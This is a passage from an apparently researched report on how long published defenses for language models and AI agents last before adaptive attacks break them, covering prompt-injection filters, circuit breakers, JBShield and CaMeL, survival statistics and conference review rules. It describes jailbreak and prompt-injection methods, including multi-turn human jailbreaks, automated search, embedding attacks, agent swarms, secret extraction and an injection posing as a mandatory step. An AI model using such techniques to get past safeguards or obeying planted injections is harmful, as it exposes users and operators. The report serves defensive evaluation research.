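The 1% figure for Spotlighting looks less impressive because Nasr and colleagues measured it themselves with AgentDojo's static attacks, on a model that already had MetaSecAlign's training. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the success rate of those attacks only from 30% to 28%, so it hardly helped even in the easy test. GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack with or without a defense, so a paper that tested only on that model could have reported 0% for any defense.

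PIGuard stopped some of the search attacks, so it is better described as partly broken. But it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. MetaSecAlign mainly slowed the attacker. The search still succeeded in 96% of scenarios, but it typically needed 37 queries to succeed, compared with 14 against an ordinary Llama model of the same size.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses made models no more robust than having no defense. Their GPT-5 Mini results partly contradict this, since Spotlighting reduced the search's success from 75% to 47%. That may be a real benefit or luck, because they ran the search once per scenario and say results vary a lot between runs. They also expect a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini.

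### People against automated search

The contest and the search attack overlapped on 29 scenarios. For each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares up to several hundred people with a single run of a program, so it is weak evidence about whether a person is better at this than a machine. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

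The collective figure is still more relevant to security, because a deployed system faces everyone who wants to attack it. The figure also means that researchers can run a good automated attack on their own defense, see it fail in a third of cases, and be wrong to consider the defense secure in any of them. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend some time trying to break their own defenses by hand and to make it easy for others to try.

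### Earlier breaks of the same defenses

Several of the twelve defenses had already failed publicly. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in June 2024 in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, and released code and models a few weeks later. Within days, Thompson and Sklar posted a short investigation, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. They found that the defense raised the model's refusal rate on a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts from 4% to 38.5%, and that attackers could bypass it by changing the opening words they try to force the model to produce.

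Thompson and Sklar called this a "moderate vulnerability", and readers debated whether even that was justified, since the two had shown it on only one example. One commenter on the post asked how much more work the defense made for attackers, which a single success can't show. Another replied that a security method should be judged by its worst cases. Both points are reasonable, but the first concerns a weaker claim than robustness. Thompson and Sklar considered the defense a major step forward.

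Later in July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) showed in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that an attacker with the model's weights could defeat the defense. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. This attacker can adjust those numbers directly, which again allows the smooth search that works so well on images. Zou and colleagues had included this attack in their own tests and reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% on their two models. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack and reached 100% on both. They thank Zou and colleagues for code and help, and note that this kind of attack matters mostly for models whose weights are public. The version of the Circuit Breakers paper published at NeurIPS 2024 still claimed protection against "powerful unseen attacks".

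In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) noted that researchers were testing jailbreak defenses with single messages, although people normally talk to chatbots over several turns. They hired experienced testers to attack four defenses using only a chat window, with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Each tester had 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same one. Human reviewers and then an automatic grader checked the successes.

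The gap was largest for Cygnet, a closed model that Gray Swan AI built using circuit breakers. The original paper reported a 0% success rate for every automated attack on it, while Li and colleagues' human testers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests. On the other three defenses, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks. Successful attempts took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and about 92% of them needed more than one message.

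Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the human and automated attacks, because the people had several turns and the programs only one. The result is still arguably a break and not just a narrowing of the original claim. Although the earlier tests covered single messages, Zou and colleagues had claimed protection against unseen attacks without that limit, and chatbot users often send more than one message. The automated tests also ranked the defenses wrongly. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than the open circuit-breaker model did, but the human testers jailbroke it more often.

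*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, March 2025) tested eight prompt-injection defenses, including Prompt Sandwiching and the Protect AI classifier, and bypassed each one more than half of the time with attacks adapted to it. The classifier caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other. Both agents used small open models, and the attacker had full access to the model and the defense. Automated gradient attacks (GCG or its variants) were enough to break seven of the eight defenses on these models.

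StruQ had also fared poorly against attacks by then. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jia and colleagues had raised the attack success rate against it to nearly 100% on one benchmark. In July 2025, Pandya and colleagues achieved attack success rates as high as 85% to 95% against StruQ and SecAlign, the predecessor of MetaSecAlign. StruQ appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium that August, and SecAlign appeared at another leading security conference in the autumn.

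Two of the people behind these defenses had meanwhile begun working on attacks. Sander Schulhoff, whose guide to Prompt Sandwiching Nasr and colleagues cite as the defense's source, helped run their contest, and Chawin Sitawarin, a co-author of StruQ, wrote their search attack.

### Breaks since October 2025

JBShield is a jailbreak defense that reads two signals from inside the model, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and blocks a prompt only if both are high. The JBShield paper reported a 0% success rate for a version of GCG modified to weaken the first signal and strengthen the second. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, May 2026) used an attack that only tried to keep the harmful-content signal low, which is enough to avoid being blocked. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five configurations, and 53.4% in the best one. Against the full system, which also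 tries to correct the model's behavior, it succeeded 30.7% of the time. The JBShield paper had made the same kind of mistake as several image-classifier papers by giving its adaptive attack an objective that was harder to meet than necessary.

Other recent tests have targeted models trained to resist prompt injection. *BrowseSafe++*, published in October 2026, tested hijacking attacks on seven models across 1,024 web-browsing tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When researchers could revise the injections up to 64 times, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five.

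Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a stronger attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026). They tested four Gemini models, with the additional defenses outside the model switched off, and three open-weight models. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams shared notes while searching for a text that would make the target model call an unrelated tool. The agents had up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The open-weight models each resisted in 1% of scenarios, while Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66%, the highest rate of the seven models.

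They also changed the attacker while keeping the target the same. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for the first 150 attempts when three weaker Gemini models ran the swarm, but in 87% of scenarios when it attacked itself. A team with only the weaker attackers would have seen a perfect score and could not have known it was temporary. Defenses can therefore fail as attackers get better models, even if the original testers made no mistakes.

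The models have also become harder to attack. In 2025, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against undefended Gemini-2.5 Pro in at least half of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 13 queries. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outer defenses switched on, also in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. The attackers differed, so the comparison is rough, but the change is large.

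An attacker's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The gap suggests that some scenarios are much harder than others, and that an attacker gains less and less from repeating the same methods. Still, a developer who reported only the single-attempt rate would understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

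Some defense papers have begun to make narrower claims. *RAISED* (2026), a training defense published in October, claims robustness only to static attacks. The paper also reports an adaptive attack, but for most configurations the attack never had a success to learn from. The paper does not count this in the defense's favor, on the grounds that a failed attack run is not evidence of robustness. Its narrower claim will probably last longer than most, but it gives users less assurance.

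*Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026) audited defenses that process a prompt before the model sees it. Every single-turn defense in the audit made at least one attack more successful on at least one model, and the largest effect in the study was an increase in attack success. On all six models, results from single messages did not predict results from conversations.

### What has held so far

The defenses with the best records make security decisions outside the model under attack, but few have faced attackers as strong as those of October 2025.

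*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an April 2026 study by the security company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, tested nine configurations. It put three secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them over up to 500 rounds of ten attacks each. Screening the user's input failed after 39 rounds, adding written rules against disclosure failed after 49, and placing the rules both before and after the prompt failed after 277. An output filter that blocks any response containing text from the instructions never let a secret through.

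That zero doesn't show that the secrets were safe, because the filter and the program that scored the attacks both searched for exact text. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it in a simple code, the filter would have missed it and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. The attacker also learned from those scores, so it had no reason to try either method. The authors acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss encoded and reworded secrets. The test does show that an attacker can't persuade a text search to ignore a match, which is an advantage over the other defenses.

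CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues posted in March 2025, goes further by redesigning the whole agent. A model first turns the user's request into a short program, without seeing any outside text, and an ordinary interpreter then runs the program. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients, and checks the labels before the agent acts. If the user asks the agent to send a colleague the notes from a meeting, an instruction hidden in the notes cannot add a step that deletes files, because the program already exists and has no such step. The instruction might still corrupt the data that a step uses, which the label checks are meant to catch.

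Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections of the kind it claims to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens, and developers have to rewrite their agents to adopt it. The CaMeL paper demonstrates side channels through which an attacker can infer private data, for example from which steps the program takes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the restricted form of Python used in CaMeL's programs still has features that make it hard to guarantee in advance where information will flow.

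Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their study because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios, where the agent could plan all its steps before reading anything. They say such defenses suit only a limited set of tasks, and suggest testing them on tasks where the agent must decide what to do next from what it reads. Their reason for the exclusion is sound, but five of them also co-wrote the CaMeL paper, so it would be better for an independent team to run that test.

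Narisetty and colleagues argue that confidence in this class of defenses is premature because most published results come from static attacks. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permissions. Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one handwritten attack, and describe the result as consistent with such defenses being harder to beat, not as proof. Static tests matter less for CaMeL than for a filter, because CaMeL's main protection comes from its design, not from exposure to similar attacks. The parts of CaMeL that need adversarial testing are its labels, permissions and side channels.

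The newest candidate is the replacement for JBShield that Derya and Sunar proposed in *Revisiting JBShield*. It compares signals from several layers of the model with the patterns that ordinary prompts produce, and flags prompts that don't fit. When Derya and Sunar attacked it with full knowledge of its design, they succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This is a better test than most defenses get from the people who propose them. But the original JBShield paper also reported a failed adaptive attack, and nobody besides Derya and Sunar has yet published an attack on the replacement.

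### Dates and lifespans

The table gives the earliest public break among the studies above, so a defense's lifespan would be shorter if an earlier break appeared elsewhere. The lifespan is a range where only the year of a defense's first appearance is certain. Model Armor is not included because it is a commercial service without a clear publication date.

| Defense | First public | Conference | First public break | Lifespan |
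|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | 2023 | None | March 2025 | 15 to 26 months |
| StruQ | February 2024 | USENIX Security, August 2025 | By July 2025 | At most 17 months; broken before the conference |
| Spotlighting | March 2024 | None | October 2025 | 19 months |
| Protect AI Detector | 2024 | None | March 2025 | 3 to 14 months |
| RPO | By August 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 | October 2025 | At least 14 months |
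| Circuit Breakers | June 2024 | NeurIPS, December 2024 | July 2024 | 1 month; broken 5 months before the conference |
| Cygnet | June 2024 | Same paper | August 2024 | 2 months |
| PromptGuard 2 | April 2025 | None | October 2025 | 6 months |
| Data Sentinel | By May 2025 | IEEE S&P, May 2025 | October 2025 | 5 months from the conference |
| MetaSecAlign | July 2025 | None | October 2025 | 3 months |
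| MELON | By July 2025 | ICML, July 2025 | October 2025 | 3 months from the conference |
| PIGuard | By July 2025 | Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2025 | October 2025 (partial) | 3 months from the conference |
| JBShield | 2025 | USENIX Security, August 2025 | May 2026 | 9 to 16 months |
| CaMeL | March 2025 | IEEE Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, 2026 | None, apart from side channels its authors disclosed | Claim still standing |
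| JBShield's replacement | May 2026 | None | None | Claim still standing; no outside test |

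## Measuring how long a defense lasts

Most of the defenses in the two tables of dates are there only because somebody broke them, so averaging the last columns would not give a typical lifespan.

Many of the lifespans also depend on when a single study came out. Seven of the fifteen rows for language-model defenses end in October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues posted their results. The same search attack beat both Spotlighting, which had lasted 19 months, and MetaSecAlign, which had lasted 3, and the difference is due to Spotlighting appearing 16 months earlier. If the study had come out a year later, both would have lasted a year longer, unless someone else had broken them first. For the same reason, the tables don't show whether language-model defenses fail faster than image-classifier defenses did.

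### How attackers choose their targets

Tramèr and colleagues considered only accepted papers, and they could get the code for all thirteen defenses they chose. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) says more loosely that the thirteen "looked interesting". He also estimates that between 50 and 100 defenses were submitted to each of the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, so thirteen papers from two years are a small share of the defenses people were writing.

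Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve defenses they tested, but they picked recent, well-known ones, so the sample doesn't support a statistical estimate of how many other defenses they could break. If they had drawn the twelve at random from a large pool, the result would mean, with 95% confidence, that the same attackers could break at least 78% of the pool (0.78¹² is about 0.05).

Other defenses are attacked because they look weak. Sabre's paper contained impossible numbers, and Carlini says a defense with such visible evaluation flaws is usually easy to break. In the same post, he offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next adversarial-example defense at one of four top security conferences before he did. He excluded machine-learning conferences because they publish too many such defenses, so breaking an equally weak one at ICML would not have earned the dinner.

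Researchers also get little academic credit for breaking a single defense. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues say that researchers don't usually count this as a contribution, and that published attack papers tend to break eight to thirteen defenses together by identifying a new way that defenses fail. Someone who breaks one obscure defense may never write it up, and someone who tries and fails has even less to publish.

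The defenses nobody attacked could easily be worse than the ones in the tables. Carlini says that many defenses posted as preprints have obvious flaws and never get into a conference, so an attacker who looks only at accepted papers skips some of the weakest. This may lower the share of attacked defenses that turn out to be broken, while choosing papers that look suspicious raises it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

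### How many defenses nobody has attacked

Carlini and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether AI agents can break image-classifier defenses. Their search for defenses to include gives a rough idea of how many exist.

| Step | Papers left | What the step removed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect ten years of arXiv papers | 612,495 | – |
| Sort them with a simple text classifier | Just over 10,000 | Papers on other subjects |
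| Sort again with a language model, GPT-4o | 1,652 | Papers that don't seem to propose a defense, such as those on attacks |
| Look for linked code, then select by hand | 211 | Papers without public code, mistakes by the language model, and defenses too similar to others |
| Try to run the code | 46 | Papers whose code did not work after a few hours of effort |

None of these figures is an exact count of defenses. The 1,652 include some papers that don't propose one, because Carlini and colleagues told the language model to keep doubtful cases. The 211 leave out real defenses, including most of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, since an attack on one variant would probably work on the others. The last step doesn't test whether the defenses work. Most of the failures at that step came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions, and Carlini and colleagues stress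 that they are not claiming those papers contain errors.

They count over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective by early 2025. Thirty is less than 2% of the 1,652 and 14% of the 211, although some of the thirty may not be among the 211. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports over 50 such defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, which would still be only 3% of the 1,652.

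These percentages are not failure rates, because outsiders have published no attacks on most of the remaining defenses. Public leaderboards have tested some of them with standard attacks, but the same paper notes that leaderboards barred defenses that used randomness or steps without a usable gradient. Many of the defenses that failed in 2018 had these features. The AI agents in *AutoAdvExBench* have also attacked the defenses whose code ran, and the best combination of agents broke 37% of them. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified a defense or set it up badly, so a successful attack is not conclusive.

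Saying that nobody has broken a defense can mean very different things. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training remains unbroken after years of attempts to break it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists it among the few approaches that hold up against adaptive attacks, along with randomized smoothing, which has a provable guarantee. But that guarantee typically covers only perturbations smaller than ones people already fail to notice.

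Other defenses are unbroken because nobody has seriously tried to break them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) examined two recent defenses with no known break. It first tested the original papers' attacks on classifiers altered so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. One paper's attack found such an example only 4% of the time, so its failure against the real defense was almost no evidence of robustness. A better attack reduced one defense's robust accuracy from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%. Until then, a list of unbroken defenses would have included that defense alongside adversarial training.

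*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* predicted in February 2025 that outside tests would become rarer for language models, because attacks on them take more resources and work less well. This looks too pessimistic for prominent defenses, given the breaks over the next two years. It may still be right about the rest, since even Nasr and colleagues, backed by several large AI companies, tested only twelve defenses.

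### Counting the defenses that still stand

The lifespan of an unbroken defense is unknown. CaMeL appeared in March 2025 and its main claim still stood in December 2026, so its lifespan is at least 20 months. Statisticians call such a lifespan censored. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* gives several causes of censoring, including too little time having passed and researchers losing contact with a patient.

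The usual way to include censored cases is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), multiplied over every tᵢ ≤ t.

S(t) is the estimated probability that a defense stays unbroken for longer than t months. Each tᵢ is an age at which at least one defense broke, dᵢ is the number that broke at that age, and nᵢ is the number that were unbroken and still under observation just before it. Each factor is the share of those nᵢ defenses that did not break at age tᵢ, and ∏ means that the factors are multiplied together.

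Suppose a researcher follows ten defenses. Attackers break five of them, at 3, 6, 6, 12 and 18 months after publication. The other five are unbroken when the study ends. Because they came out at different times, she has followed them for 4, 9, 15, 24 and 24 months.

| Age in months (tᵢ) | Unbroken and still followed (nᵢ) | Breaks (dᵢ) | 1 − dᵢ/nᵢ | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 90% |
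| 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 67.5% |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 54% |
| 18 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 36% |

Between the first two rows, nᵢ falls by two because one defense broke at 3 months and another was only 4 months old when the study ended. The 4-month-old defense counts in the first row because the researcher knows it survived past 3 months, but it can't count as having survived to 6 months.

The median lifespan is 18 months, when the estimate first drops below 50%. If she had left out the unbroken defenses, as a list of famous breaks does, the median would have been 6 months, and the share lasting more than a year would have been 20% (one of five) instead of the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 54%. Treating every unbroken defense as a permanent success causes the opposite error. The share surviving past 18 months would then be 50% (five of ten) instead of 36%, because three young defenses would be counted as survivors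 before they were that old.

The method assumes that the defenses the researcher stops following would have failed at the same rate as the others. This is doubtful because old code may stop running. If nobody attacks a defense in its first few years, its software may break and make it too much trouble to attack. The defense then stays recorded as unbroken for a reason unrelated to its strength.

A worse problem is that the formula counts a defense as being at risk whether or not anyone is attacking it. If nobody ever tried to break the two invented defenses that reached 24 months, the 36% would partly measure neglect. The researcher could start timing each defense at the first serious outside attack, but she would need records of failed attacks, which few people publish.

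### Waiting, attacking and publishing

A published lifespan adds together three periods:

lifespan = W + A + P,

where W is the wait until someone starts the attack that eventually succeeds, A is the time that attack takes to develop, and P is the delay before the public hears about it.

Usually only the total time from a defense's publication to its break is known. The honeypot detector was partially broken 17 months after its preprint appeared. Carlini recorded himself going from his first look at the code to the finished attack in 2.5 hours, so nearly all of the 17 months was spent waiting or publishing. With Sabre, Carlini held back a finished one-line attack for six weeks while he asked the authors and the conference chairs for details of the next fix.

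The lifespan of a defense depends partly on when, or whether, researchers try to break it. If they stopped attacking defenses, average lifespans would rise without any defense becoming more secure. A company choosing a defense should care most about how hard it is to break, because an attacker targeting the company won't wait for a conference and has no reason to publish.

Software security has better data on this. Ablon's RAND Corporation study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, analyzed 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. A private group had collected them between 2002 and 2016, while the flaws were still publicly unknown. Many of the flaws were still secret at the end of that period, so Ablon estimated their lifespans with the Kaplan–Meier method. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half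 years. To estimate the average, 6.9 years, Ablon fitted a smooth curve to the data and extended it past the last observation.

Over 70% of the exploits took a month or less to develop, and Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) reports a median of 22 days. A flaw could stay out of public view for years even though an expert needed only weeks to exploit it. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed only 5.7% of the flaws the group held. Ablon cautions that the results apply only to similar collections, and AI researchers who break a defense generally want to publish. But the figures still show how far public knowledge can lag behind what a private attacker can do.

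### A full count from cryptography

No published study appears to have systematically measured how long AI defenses last, by listing every defense and recording either when it was broken or that it was still unbroken when the study ended. The closest reviews collected other facts. *SoK* (2025), for example, reviewed 181 conference papers on backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training) and two popular older defenses. It recorded each defense's year and conference, the attacks used to test it, and whether any of those attacks was adaptive, but not whether or when someone later broke the defense.

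Cryptographers have come closer to measuring how long a defense lasts. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) followed all 69 complete submissions that NIST posted in 2017 for its competition to find encryption and signature schemes able to withstand quantum computers. Bernstein counted a scheme as broken if a known attack was easier than guessing the key of AES-128, a standard cipher, and counted doubtful cases as unbroken.

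Attackers broke 21 of the 69 schemes by the end of the first round in January 2019, and another 12 by November 2023. So about 70% survived the first round, and 52% were still unbroken in November 2023. Bernstein could use simple percentages instead of a Kaplan–Meier estimate because all the schemes started together and he checked each of them up to the same date. For an older competition with 15 submissions, he cites an estimate that a scheme had about a one-in-three chance of being publicly broken within twelve months.

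Expert selection did not lower the failure rate. NIST chose 28 of the 48 schemes that were unbroken after the first round, and attackers later broke 10 of them (36%), compared with 2 of the 20 that NIST did not choose (10%). Bernstein suggests that NIST may have preferred fast schemes that were also less secure, or that its choice may have drawn attackers to the schemes it chose, but he can't decide between these explanations. He also points out that the breaks were not independent, since one line of attack broke four of the selected schemes at once.

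A conference's choice of papers could have the same effect on AI defenses. If accepted defenses fail more often than rejected ones, reviewers might have chosen badly, or attackers might only be targeting defenses in the proceedings. Recent acceptances are also hard to judge. Bernstein notes that when a selection process excludes schemes already known to be broken, none of its choices are known to be broken on the day it makes them, and it takes years of further attacks to find out whether it chose well.

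The ICLR 2018 study is the nearest equivalent for AI defenses, but one team attacked all the defenses at about the same time. The study therefore gives only one point on a survival curve, the failure rate three months after submission.

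## Review calendars and concurrent-work rules

Conferences take about three to five months to decide on a paper, and researchers keep publishing new attacks in the meantime. ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML each have a concurrent-work rule, which excuses authors from comparing their work with papers that came out shortly before the deadline or after it. If reviewers also ignored recent attacks because of these rules, conferences could accept defenses that those attacks already break.

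### The current rules

For its 2026 conference, ICLR told reviewers to treat a paper as contemporaneous if a peer-reviewed venue had published it within two months of the submission deadline. The deadline was 24 September 2025, so the cutoff was 24 July. Preprints had a wider exemption. ICLR does not count arXiv, the preprint site most machine-learning researchers use, as a peer-reviewed venue, so authors didn't have to compare their work with a paper posted only there, even if it was years old. ICLR strongly encouraged authors to cite such papers if they knew of them, and reviewers could point them out, but a missing comparison "cannot be a basis for rejection".

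NeurIPS set its 2026 cutoff for concurrent work at 1 March, 66 days before the deadline of 6 May. It treats preprints like any other papers, so it goes by the date a paper first appeared online. Reviewers should generally not reject a submission because of how it compares with later work, but NeurIPS still expects authors to cite and discuss that work, and to run experimental comparisons where feasible. A paper that influenced the submission counts as prior work even if it appeared after the cutoff. The area chair decides doubtful cases, including what counts as the date of publication.

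ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* excuses authors from discussing work that became public less than two months before the full-paper deadline. For the 2026 conference, that meant work made public after 28 November 2025. Reviewers should treat such work as independent research, unless the two papers share an author.

| | ICLR 2026 | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work counts as concurrent if | A peer-reviewed venue published it on or after 24 July 2025 | It became public after 28 November 2025 | It appeared online after 1 March 2026 |
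| Preprints | Exempt at any age | Same cutoff as other work | Same cutoff as other work |
| What authors should do about it | Cite it if they know of it (encouraged) | Nothing, though discussion is welcome | Cite and discuss it, and compare where feasible |
| What reviewers may not do | Reject a paper for a missing comparison | Treat it as prior work | Reject a paper because of the comparison |

For its 2026 conference, ICLR shortened the window for contemporaneous work, which made authors responsible for more peer-reviewed papers. The new rule also removed reviewers' discretion to reject a paper over a missing comparison. The 2025 reviewer guide had given the window as four months, although its cutoff, 1 July 2024, was only three months before the deadline. It excused authors for not knowing about papers that were only on arXiv, but told reviewers to use their own judgment and to ask the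 area chair if in doubt. For the 2025 conference, ICLR also asked area chairs to check that reviews respected the definition of contemporaneous work.

ICLR's author guidelines for 2027 contain no concurrent-work rule. ICLR may still have the rule, because in 2026 it was in the reviewer guide.

### How old a "recent" paper can be

Conferences count the window back from the submission deadline, but the exemption lasts until the decision. The table shows how old the oldest exempt work could be by then. It uses the decision date in ICLR's 2026 *Call for Papers*, the decision date ICML gave its reviewers, and the dates in ICLR's 2027 call for papers.

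| Conference | Paper deadline | Decisions | Days between | Oldest exempt work at decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 24 September 2025 | 25 January 2026 | 123 | 6 months (preprints: no limit) |
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 92 | 5 months |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 141 | Nearly 7 months |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 82 | – |

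Under a two-month window, authors therefore don't have to compare with work that will be five to seven months old by the time the conference accepts their paper. That is a long time for a language-model defense. MetaSecAlign, for example, lasted three months.

ICLR shortened its schedule from 123 days in 2026 to 82 in 2027. This leaves less time for new attacks to appear, so an accepted paper should be less out of date. But ICLR also cut the discussion between reviewers and authors from 22 days to 13, so they have less time to deal with the attacks that do appear.

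### Comparing with a method and testing a claim

If one team proposes a faster way to train a network and another team posts an even faster one a week later, the first team's measurements are still correct, but their method is less impressive. A recent attack on a defense can do more damage, because it may show that the defense paper's main claim was false from the start.

In a blog post on the 2027 submission policies, ICLR's program chairs say reviewers judge correctness and significance separately. Correctness is whether the main claims come with convincing evidence, and significance is whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. A comparison with a rival method mostly bears on significance, while a working attack bears on correctness.

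None of the three concurrent-work rules mentions attacks. They limit what authors have to compare with or discuss, and what reviewers may conclude if a comparison is missing or unfavorable. Their wording does not stop a reviewer from using a recent attack as evidence that a claim is false.

Other instructions suggest that reviewers should consider a successful attack on a paper's defense. ICLR asked its 2026 reviewers to determine whether a paper's results were correct and scientifically rigorous. ICML has reviewers score soundness separately from significance, and holds high-impact ideas to the same standard of soundness as modest ones. It also requires reviewers to tell the area chair about anything that may be a reason to reject a paper. Authors who discover a significant error before the final version comes out must promptly notify the program chairs, then correct or retract the paper.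 ICML does not say whether a successful attack is such an error, but it seems to be one when the paper claims that the attack should fail.

The two questions are easy to confuse. A reviewer who writes that the authors "should evaluate against" a recent attack paper could mean that they should run the attack on their own defense, or that they should compare their results with those in the paper. Authors who would rather do neither can reply that the paper is contemporaneous, and an area chair checking reviews against the rule might agree.

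### A defense submitted to ICLR 2026

In an invented example, a team submits a paper to ICLR on 24 September 2025. The paper describes a filter that protects AI agents from prompt injection. The filter reduces the attack success rate from 30% to 2% in a test with existing attacks. The team claims the filter also works against attackers who know its design.

ICLR's reviewers start work on 10 October, the same day Nasr and colleagues post their preprint on breaking twelve defenses, four of which are filters. One of the team's reviewers reads it before her review is due on 1 November.

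The reviewer can't recommend rejecting the paper for not comparing the team's filter with the results in the preprint. The preprint came out 16 days after the deadline and is only on arXiv, and either fact alone would exempt it under the concurrent-work rule.

She can object that a test with existing attacks doesn't support a claim about attackers who know the design. This was true before the preprint appeared, and researchers had been making the same point for years. She can also ask the team to run an adaptive attack. ICLR let reviewers request limited additional experiments that helped validate existing results. That would cover a few dozen attacks written for this filter, but not a public contest with 500 participants like the one in the preprint.

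If the team has submitted code, the reviewer can attack the filter herself. One of the successful injections that Nasr and colleagues published presents the attacker's task as a mandatory step before the user's request can go ahead. If she writes 20 injections of this kind and 15 get past the filter, she can report this as direct evidence that the claim is false, regardless of the technique's age. Few reviewers are likely to do this, since ICLR encouraged authors to submit code but did not require it, and reviewers didn't have to look at it.

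She might also argue that the new filter will probably fail because four similar ones did. Those failures are a good reason to ask for an adaptive test, but they don't refute the claim. The team could fairly reply that their filter works differently and that PIGuard, one of the four, did stop some of the attacks.

The team receives the reviews on 11 November and has until 3 December to discuss them. In the actual conference, the discussion ended early. On 27 November, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview, the website it uses for reviewing, had exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. It stopped reviewers from editing their reviews that day. The next day, it restored all reviews and scores to their 11 November versions and gave every paper a new area chair. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) says it asked the new area chairs to infer what would have happened if the discussion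 had continued.

If the reviewer had lowered her score on 20 November because the filter failed an adaptive test, ICLR would have restored the old score. Her comments and the team's replies would have remained, and the new area chair was supposed to read them. ICLR reports that decisions followed reviewers' opinions much as they had in earlier years, but that is an average over thousands of papers and doesn't show how cases like this one turned out.

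If ICLR rejects the paper on 25 January, the team can send it to ICML, whose deadline is three days later. By then the preprint will have been public for 110 days, so ICML will no longer treat it as concurrent, and reviewers can expect the team to discuss it. The exemption would therefore protect the paper for only one round of reviewing. If ICLR accepts the paper, it never goes through another round. If ICLR rejects it and the team waits for a later ICLR with the same rule as in 2026, the preprint would still be exempt unless a peer-reviewed venue had published it.

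### Anonymity rules can hide a break

The reviewer has a different problem if someone has already broken the filter she is reviewing. This can happen when authors post a preprint before or during review, which all three conferences allow.

The quickest way to find an attack on a defense is to search for the defense by name, but the results would probably include the preprint, which lists its authors. To keep reviewing anonymous, ICML tells reviewers not to search the internet for papers they are reviewing. NeurIPS tells them not to actively look for preprints, though coming across one is not a conflict of interest. ICLR recommended that reviewers ignore any arXiv version they see.

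Reviewers may still search the literature on the paper's topic, though ICML asks them to do so only after reading the paper at least once. A careful search would often find a well-known attack, but it could easily miss a short blog post about one defense. Several of the breaks of Sabre and language-model defenses first appeared as such posts or as brief preprints. The anonymity rules may therefore keep reviewers from using the strongest evidence available, a break of the same defense, even though the concurrent-work rules don't forbid it.

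### What authors can change during review

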